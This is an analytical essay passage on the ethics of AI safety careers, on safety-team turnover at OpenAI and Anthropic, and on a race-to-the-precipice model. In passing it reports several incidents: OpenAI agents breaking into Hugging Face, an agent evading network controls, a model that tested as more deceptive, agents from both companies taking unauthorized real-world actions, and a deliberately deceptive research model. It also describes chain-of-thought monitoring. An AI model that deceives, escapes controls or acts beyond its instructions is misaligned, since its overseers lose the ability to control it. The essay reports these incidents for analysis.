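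Carlsmith accepted this version of the replacement argument with reservations. He preferred coordinated limits that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to do it safely. Still, he thought Anthropic was probably doing more good than harm, and the AI industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure that Anthropic was doing more good than harm than he would have liked.

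Carlsmith did not base his own decision on that judgement. He argued that a person can be right to work at an organisation that does more harm than good, if her own work there does good. He said he knew safety-minded people who were right to work in institutions he thought much worse than Anthropic. Lepora and Goodin's distinction allows for this, since a helper may contribute little to the wrong and prevent a lot of harm. Kutz would ask whether Carlsmith could design Claude's character without taking part in building Claude. A well-designed character probably makes the model safer, but it also makes the model a better product, so the job does not fit neatly into either kind of post.

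Carlsmith also did not claim that a less careful person would otherwise have got the job. His reasons for taking it were that the work might matter a great deal, that his background suited him to it, and that he would learn how AI companies operate. He acknowledged the argument that the work might not help much, because most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not stop those models.

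He discussed several drawbacks of joining. Anthropic already employed a large share of the people who worry about AI safety, and he admitted that he was adding to that concentration. His presence might lead people to trust the company more than they should. He might absorb his colleagues' opinions, or become dependent on his salary and shares. He had negotiated the right to publish his views on AI without the company's approval, except about his work there. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could not write as much as he wanted.

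Carlsmith recognized that he was choosing an evil when he made the choice, and his essay makes it easier for others to notice if he later changes his mind. However, its conditions for leaving are vague. He wrote that Anthropic might at some point need to drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would. A reader asked in a comment what conditions would make that the right decision, which the essay does not specify. Without an answer, it would be easy to accept each new model as only slightly more dangerous than the last, which is the pattern Arendt described.

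Carlsmith's candour also affects how complicit he is. On Lepora and Goodin's account, somebody who writes that a company may help to end the human species, and then joins it, is more responsible for his contribution than a colleague who has never thought about the risk. But few people would think better of Carlsmith if he had avoided the question. This kind of score measures how much a person has to justify, and Carlsmith had at least tried to justify his choice in public.

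### What a better forecast would settle

Suppose an honest employer showed each applicant the shortlist, with a reliable record of how careful each candidate had been. Glover's obscure scientist would then know most of what he needed. He should probably take the job if the next candidate was reckless, but there would be little point if that candidate was as careful as he was. The list would also matter to Todd and MacAskill, because they allow exceptions when the benefits are large enough.

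Williams would still disagree with Glover, because their dispute is about whether George must base his life choices on such a record. Kutz would still hold the engineer accountable for what she helped to build, and her complicity score on Lepora and Goodin's scale would be the same whoever the next candidate was. They might, however, change their view of whether she was right to accept that complicity.

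Arendt's objection depends on facts about the people who stay and what their superiors will ask of them next. An applicant could learn more about these facts from the organisation's history than from its shortlist of candidates. Carlsmith would need to know how the rest of the industry would behave without Anthropic. Even if he knew that, he would have to decide how large a chance of human extinction a person may help to create because somebody else would have created a larger one.

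## Who filled the safety posts vacated at OpenAI and other AI companies?

When a researcher leaves a safety post, the company may replace her with somebody less careful, or it may close the post or leave it empty, which is worse in the harm model. At OpenAI, most of the people who took over the leading safety posts had experience in safety, but several of the teams did not last.

### The lead on alignment

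Jan Leike joined OpenAI in 2021, after the departures that led to the founding of Anthropic, and came to lead OpenAI's alignment research. He in effect succeeded some of the people who had left, and he took safety seriously. He resigned in 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting it.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Both men announced their resignations in the same week of May 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike complained that his team had been "struggling for compute" despite the promise, and said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. That Friday OpenAI said it was closing the team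 and integrating its members into the rest of its research.

John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, took over Leike's role. He kept it for about three months before moving in August 2024 to Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. Schulman was hardly a careless successor, but he inherited a smaller job. Leike had led a dedicated team that had been promised a fifth of the computing power. An equally careful person would remove less harm without that team and computing power, so in the model b' depends on what the employer gives the successor as well as on who the successor is. The loss may have been smaller than the promise suggests, since Leike had complained that he was not getting the computing power.

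By July 2026, Mia Glaese was OpenAI's head of alignment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that OpenAI then made her vice president of research and safety, a new and larger job in which she oversees all the safety teams. The post of alignment lead has therefore lasted five years and at least two changes of holder, but its current holder is also responsible for research.

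### The head of preparedness

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023, headed by Aleksander Madry of MIT. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that OpenAI later moved Madry to work on AI reasoning and that other researchers in the team left soon afterwards. Because Madry did not resign, a count of departures from the company would miss his move from a safety post to one closer to building AI.

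In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, reports that the company had filled the post by early February. The base pay of up to $555,000 suggests that OpenAI did not expect many good candidates.

The new head was Dylan Scandinaro, who had spent nine months at Anthropic, where he was listed as a member of an AI safety team. Before that, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind for almost three years, working on synthetic data for its Gemini models, which is closer to building models than to safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes his warning, on taking the job, about "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met, but employers usually praise new hires, so Scandinaro's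 statement and his choice of employer in 2025 are better evidence of his scruples. Neither suggests that he has fewer than Madry, though his record in safety was short.

His appointment also illustrates the chain of replacements. OpenAI filled its vacancy by creating one at Anthropic, so whether the industry gained a safety specialist depends on whom Anthropic hired to replace him.

Six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) gives the company's reported explanation in its title. In a statement that Constantin (2026) added to the top of *OpenAI preparedness team*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the team still existed and that leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported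 to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The statement did not mention Scandinaro.

Both accounts describe senior people in separate teams, each responsible for one kind of danger, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. Constantin objects that no single team now considers all the dangers together. That would matter most for a danger that spans more than one subject, such as a model that uses hacking skills to escape from a test of something else.

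### Safety systems

The post of head of safety systems at OpenAI has changed hands most smoothly. Lilian Weng left in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, replaced her. When he announced his own departure in July 2026, OpenAI chose Jain, who had led safety teams there, as interim head while it looked for a permanent one. Heidecke and Jain already knew the work and could start at once, much as Khalatnikov could when Landau gave up his bomb calculations.

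OpenAI kept the post but put it under a research leader. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had done this with its safety organisation. Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Chen is responsible for the models that the safety staff are supposed to check.

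Chen defended the change in a memo to staff, writing that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He told Wired that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. This is reasonable, since a safety team that sees a model only in the last week before launch can do little except object. But an executive who reports to the head of research will find it awkward to overrule him, a difficulty Woodruff also had with Batzel at Livermore.

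### Two teams that closed

OpenAI's AGI readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and the team closed. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economics work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and that Brundage did not say where all the other staff would go. Nobody replaced Brundage, so r in the model was zero for his post, although some of the team's work continued elsewhere.

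Brundage was not an obvious rebel. Obsolete's *End of an Era* notes that he was one of the first to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the return of Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had dismissed.

The mission alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as apparently the successor to Superalignment, lasted under Joshua Achiam until February 2026. When OpenAI closed it, Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", and he resigned in July. The team closed even though Achiam was still at OpenAI, whereas Superalignment closed days after its leaders resigned, so somebody could argue that they would have saved it by staying.

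| Post or team | Who left it, and when | Who took over | Successor's background in safety | What happened to the post or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, and lead on alignment | Leike and Sutskever, May 2024 | Schulman, as lead on alignment | Left for Anthropic after three months | Team closed, lead kept |
| Lead on alignment | Schulman, August 2024 | Glaese, by July 2026 | Head of alignment before her promotion | Combined with a larger research job |
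| Head of preparedness | Madry, moved to other work | Scandinaro, February 2026 | Nine months at Anthropic | Reportedly split up in July 2026; OpenAI denies it |
| Head of safety systems | Weng, 2024 | Heidecke | At OpenAI since 2021 | Kept |
| Head of safety systems | Heidecke, July 2026 | Jain | Had led safety teams at OpenAI | Kept, under a research executive |
| AGI readiness | Brundage, October 2024 | Nobody | Does not apply | Closed |
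| Mission alignment | Achiam, moved in February 2026 | Nobody named | Does not apply | Closed |

None of the named successors was clearly less careful than their predecessor. But a career in safety is a crude measure of care, because two people with the same background may disagree about whether to approve a launch. The executives Leike had disagreed with also had a say in choosing later safety leaders. Thomson saw his superiors in Washington replace pessimistic experts with more obliging ones, a change that a list of the experts' former jobs would not reveal.

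### Three researchers who did not choose to leave

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

The three had been campaigning to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Many models work through a problem by writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and people can read it to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this. Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less of it. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies should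 agree not to pursue designs that hide the reasoning from people. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, and gave him a version without company secrets.

Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates whether people could lose control of AI. METR was investigating how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Korbak said he had raised concerns that METR would not get enough access. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

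On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about a new technique in OpenAI's latest model, and OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a note, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They gave no details because, they said, the company generally keeps employment matters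 private. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings.

All three deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

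Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from the investigation. OpenAI may have sincerely suspected a leak and also been relieved to lose three persistent critics. Even if nobody meant to remove critics, enforcing a strict rule about outside communication can cause a selection effect, because safety staff talk to auditors and researchers at other organisations as part of their work and so will break the rule more often than other staff.

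These three had stayed and used their influence, as the replacement argument advises. But if objecting makes dismissal more likely, it shortens the time in which staying can do good. Suppose a researcher who keeps quiet removes 5 units of harm a year and can expect to stay for ten years, for a total of 50. If she speaks up, she removes 20 units a year, but there is a one-in-three chance at the end of each year that her employer will fire her. She can then expect to remove about 59 units over the ten years, slightly more than if she keeps quiet. If the chance of dismissal is one in two, the total falls to about 40, and she does more good by keeping quiet. Her colleagues will make the same calculation after watching what happens to her. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns.

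Wang wrote that they were not the first. In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment, and Izmailov had worked on it before moving to reasoning research. That makes five people with a background in safety whom OpenAI has dismissed over their handling of information. The number of other staff it dismissed for the same reason is not public, so it is impossible to tell whether five is a lot.

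Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but OpenAI kept working with METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside its labs. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

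These assessors may do some of what the fired researchers did. OpenAI cannot move them to a product team, but it decides how much they see. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They can publish what they learn from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

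### How many safety staff have left?

Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who left OpenAI in the first months of 2024, two of whom were fired. Four of the eight, including Leike, seemed not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed it, so non-signers were at most 9% of the staff but apparently half of this group. This is some of the clearest evidence of sorting at an AI company. But signing the letter reflected people's attitude to Altman, which is only loosely connected with how carefully they would test a model, and Transformer had picked out the eight because of their views.

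Transformer also tracked the ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, listed as contributors in a December 2023 post about Superalignment grants. Five months later, only three were still at OpenAI, including Madry.

The best-known estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. In August he told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. Obsolete later gave the figure from the same report as more than half. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the safest and most capable AI systems. Kokotajlo knew the people concerned, but he was a critic of the company by then, and the total depends on whose work counts as long-term safety.

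OpenAI also more than doubled its workforce in the year to October 2024, to about 1,700 employees. If half of the long-term safety staff had left and nobody had replaced them, the long-term safety staff's share of the workforce would have fallen by more than three-quarters. The true fall was probably smaller, because OpenAI kept recruiting safety researchers. Balesni and Korbak joined after the departures of 2024, and they seem to have been at least as outspoken as most of the people who had left. OpenAI could evidently still attract careful people, though it later dismissed these two.

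Later counts cover only prominent people. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* lists Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, depending on the count. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, who left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year. David Robinson resigned in October. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. With Achiam and the three fired researchers, that makes eight named departures between July and October 2026, the same number as in early 2024. Without knowing how many safety staff OpenAI employed in either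 year, we can't tell which year's departures were a larger share of them.

### Where they went

Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, adding to the concentration of safety staff there that Carlsmith later listed as one drawback of joining. Scandinaro went the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Weng started her own company. Sharma's successor at Anthropic has received much less attention than his farewell letter.

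When safety researchers move between companies, their total number stays the same, but the industry can still become more dangerous. Suppose two companies would each do 100 units of harm without safety staff, and each researcher removes a tenth of the remaining harm at her company. With ten researchers each, the companies do about 35 units apiece, or 70 altogether. If six researchers move from one to the other, the first company does about 65.6 units and the second about 18.5. The total rises to about 84 because the six remove less harm at a company that already has ten researchers.

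The calculation assumes that researchers help only their own employer. But much alignment research is public, and Balesni and Korbak's paper had authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. If a method works equally well everywhere, it hardly matters which company employs its inventor. But testing a model before its release, or persuading an executive to delay it, requires someone inside the company.

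There are fewer cases elsewhere. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who quit within 24 hours of each other in the same week as Sharma. The article includes them among researchers who raised alarms about safety but quotes neither, so they may have left for other reasons. It names nobody from Google DeepMind. Either fewer safety staff have left DeepMind or they have left more quietly, and a list of public resignations doesn't show which.

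### Did OpenAI become less careful?

The incidents of 2026 suggest that safety at OpenAI suffered. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI had yet to answer this in court. A rise in incidents may also reflect better detection. Robinson made a similar complaint from inside the company. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that OpenAI, as it "sprints from one launch to the next", was not taking enough care.

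It is much harder to show that the departures caused the incidents. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, before Heidecke's last day and before the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, so neither can have caused it. The 2024 exits are a more plausible cause, since two more years of work by Superalignment might have produced better ways to control agents. But the agents of 2026 were far more capable than anything OpenAI had in 2024, and Chen's memo describes a pace of training and release that would have strained even a fully staffed safety team. Pressure to release products, which Leike gave as his reason for leaving, could have led to both the resignations and the incidents.

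Anthropic is the obvious comparison because it gained some of the people OpenAI lost. It has offered METR's staff nearly the same access as an employee, except to the designs of its models, while OpenAI has offered less. Yet Anthropic abandoned its unilateral safety commitment despite having so many careful employees. A company that already took safety seriously would also have found it easier to recruit such people, so Anthropic's staff may be as much a result of its policies as a cause of them.

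OpenAI has also taken some precautions since the departures. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent evaded its network controls. On 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain reportedly said had done badly on alignment tests and had been more deceptive. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

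The pauses came after embarrassing incidents and under political pressure, and the danger can grow faster than a company's precautions. But the cancelled release meets the test suggested earlier for whether a safety post does any good: whether its work has ever stopped a launch that other people wanted. Jain had taken over from Heidecke less than three months before the cancellation. Someone who resigned from her teams that summer, convinced that their tests would never delay a product, would have been wrong. OpenAI might not have acted on the same results in June, before its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

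## What happens when the people who leave found a rival company?

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their departure opened a few posts at OpenAI, where Jan Leike soon led alignment research, and their new company added a developer of frontier models to the industry. Leike and John Schulman later left OpenAI for Anthropic. Judging whether the founders were right would require comparing today's industry with one in which Anthropic never existed, which nobody can observe.

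### Why the founders left

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. They said they left to build a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment to Vox, so this explanation comes only from the founders.

Amodei gave a further reason in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In Hirschman's terms, he had given up on voice. But Hirschman's dissatisfied parents moved their children to existing schools, whereas Amodei's group founded a new company that their former employer then had to compete with.

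The founders included some of OpenAI's most important builders. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei's admirers credit him with pioneering GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT was developed from. In the harm model, leaving a job building AI does little good if the person then does the same work at a rival. The founders intended to do the same work, but more carefully.

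In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls wondering whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the risk depended on how people built and governed the technology, and was not a fixed probability like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks this matters enormously when many organisations can build powerful AI. That is clearly the situation in 2026, but it was less clear in 2021, when few companies were spending heavily on large language models. Many others started because GPT-3 and ChatGPT had shown what such models could do, so the founders' own work was part of the reason their belief that others would build them anyway came true.

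### What a careful competitor could add

Anthropic has argued that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Vox describes a 2023 project in which Evan Hubinger's team set out to build a version of Claude with the hidden aim of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to be an ordinary assistant. They wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. An outsider could try this on a weaker model, but might miss forms of deception that only a more capable model can manage. This is a good reason to give researchers access to strong models, but a weaker reason for a safety company to sell them, except that sales pay for the computing power.

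A careful company might also change how its rivals behave. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi liked the idea but suspected that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would give the rival a false impression of why it lost them.

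A large developer also has influence over policy. Big Technology reported that Amodei hoped Anthropic's growing size would help him steer the industry. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A company that sees new capabilities first can warn a slow government early, but officials have reason to wonder whether its advice serves its own business. Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to get rules that would favour the company. Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere.

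These benefits have to outweigh the harm the new company itself does. Suppose two companies would each do 100 units of harm, and a careful third company does 40. If the newcomer takes no work from the others, the total rises from 200 to 240, and its example has to reduce its rivals' harm by a fifth to bring the total back to 200. If it takes over a tenth of their work, their harm falls to 180, and its example has to reduce that by about 11%. If it takes no work and its arrival makes the others hurry, so that each does 10% more harm, its example has to reduce their harm by about 27%. Nobody has measured any of these effects for Anthropic.

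### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competitors might make one another hurry. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability k and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest k − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

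Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the rival stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), so it stays behind only if s is at most Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

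| Companies' capabilities | Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8, 0.6 and a newcomer at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8, 0.6 and a newcomer at 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8, 0.6 and a newcomer at 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 and 0.6, with less enmity | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |

A new company makes the race more dangerous if it shrinks the leader's lead, and safer if it takes a bigger lead than the old leader had. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests a small lead. Extra teams also tend to shrink the lead by chance alone. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With enmity between teams at its highest, the average chance of disaster rises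 from 67% to 83%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team unsure how close its rivals are has less reason to cut its precautions to the exact level that keeps it ahead.

All the teams in the model have the same values and cut corners only because they are under pressure, so none of them is the careful competitor Anthropic hoped to be. When enmity is 0.5, a company that refused to go below a safety level of 0.7 would need a lead of 0.35 to win. With a smaller lead, it would have to lower its standard or lose. In the model, a single winner also determines the outcome, and nobody copies a good practice or passes a law.

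Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered how companies could escape from such a race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI. They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would like everyone to be careful but may gain by being less careful than the others. Companies are more likely to cooperate, they argued, when:

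- they trust each other to cooperate;
- they gain more from everyone cooperating;
- they lose less if they cooperate and others don't;
- they gain less by defecting while others cooperate;
- they lose more if everyone defects.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development," a 2019 paper co-written by Amanda Askell, recommended correcting false beliefs about AI races, collaborating on shared problems, accepting oversight and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Askell later joined Anthropic.

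### The second weapons laboratory

Edward Teller left the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for nearly the opposite reason. He thought it was working on the hydrogen bomb too slowly, and he quit in 1951 after its director gave someone else charge of that work. He and Ernest Lawrence then persuaded the government to open a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, against the recommendation of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers.

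Los Alamos finished the first full hydrogen device without Teller and exploded it on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, gave disappointing yields, and the first left part of its steel tower standing. By the end of the decade, though, the lab had designed the small warhead for the submarine-launched Polaris missile.

The most zealous advocate of the bomb left, and the people who remained completed it without slowing down. His departure may have made Los Alamos more cautious on average, which is the reverse of the usual worry about selection effects. The founders of the new laboratory could also choose colleagues who shared their enthusiasm. If a new organisation inherits its founders' temperament, it matters a good deal whether they left because the old one was too slow or because it was too careless.

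Livermore's effect on the danger is harder to judge. A second team of designers gave the United States more kinds of warhead than it would otherwise have had. But submarine missiles that an enemy could not easily destroy also gave both sides less reason to strike first. The US government was the only customer of both laboratories and could have slowed them together, whereas AI companies have many customers and no government has yet set their pace.

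### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

According to a 2024 profile in Time magazine, Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly because it feared setting off a dangerous race. Vox reports that when Anthropic released Claude in 2023, only users it had approved could use the first version.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times the following February that OpenAI's executives had worried that rivals might release a chatbot first, and that staff had prepared ChatGPT in 13 days. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in The Atlantic that the rival OpenAI's staff were hearing rumours about was Anthropic.

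If these reports are right, Anthropic hastened the race even though it held back its product, because OpenAI's managers responded to what they thought Anthropic might do. In the race model, a rival can affect the leader's precautions without ever winning. But OpenAI already had the underlying model and might have released a chatbot within months anyway, and other companies were working on similar products. So Anthropic may have brought the boom forward slightly, which is a less serious charge than having caused it.

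Ilya Sutskever took a different approach when he left OpenAI in 2024. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not rush its work. A company with no products doesn't have to compete over release dates, but it also has less to show rivals, customers or legislators, so it is less likely to start a race to the top on safety.

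### Policies that spread, and a pledge that did not last

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish similar policies.

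This looks like the best evidence for Amodei's theory, but it has other possible explanations. The group that became METR had worked on the idea and promoted it to several developers, and the British government asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic went first, which made it harder for the others to call such a policy impractical, but some of them would probably have written one anyway.

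In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), the company defended the change with the replacement argument, saying that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that all people could do was decide whether to trust the company's leaders.

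The race model gives Anthropic's reason less support than one might expect. Suppose that, of the first two companies in the table, the leader (at 0.8) refuses to go below a safety level of 0.7. Its rival (at 0.6) can then win at a safety level of just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is about 50%, compared with 60% if the leader had lowered its own standard to stay in front. The careful company loses, but the risk is lower because its rival doesn't have to reduce safety as much to beat it.

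Two changes to the example would help Anthropic's case. If a third company at 0.7 is also racing, it and the company at 0.6 push each other down to a safety level of 0.2 whether or not the careful leader joins, so the leader's refusal to race achieves nothing. If the rival is careless by nature, not just under pressure, it will build an unsafe AI however much time it has. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge therefore depends a good deal on its view of its rivals' characters.

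OpenAI had already stated in its revised framework of April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When each company can relax its rules because of the other, mutual suspicion can be enough to leave both with weaker rules than either wanted.

Companies have also copied stricter practices since then. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators is a clearer case of copying than the spread of the 2023 policies, because he was openly replying to Amodei. thezvi thought that neither company had yet given evaluators all the access it had promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

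### Two companies, similar failures

If Anthropic's founders were right to think they would build AI more carefully than OpenAI, Anthropic's models should go wrong less often or less badly. Events in the summer of 2026 cast some doubt on this. AI agents from both companies took real-world actions against their instructions, and Fortune (2026) found the companies' explanations of what went wrong similar. Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after signs that they were real.

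Both companies responded by slowing some of their work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training environments, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. Anthropic gave up some training and product work to do this, but like OpenAI, it acted only after the incidents. A commentator called Roon, whom Fortune describes as widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that next time the companies should slow down before losing control of anything.

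The incidents show that being founded to put safety first did not protect Anthropic from the kind of accident its founders had feared at other companies. They are not evidence that the two companies are equally careful, because the companies may differ in how hard they look for failures and how much they disclose.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a slowdown and said that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks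 is nearly half of a three-month lead.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors before people have time to check them.

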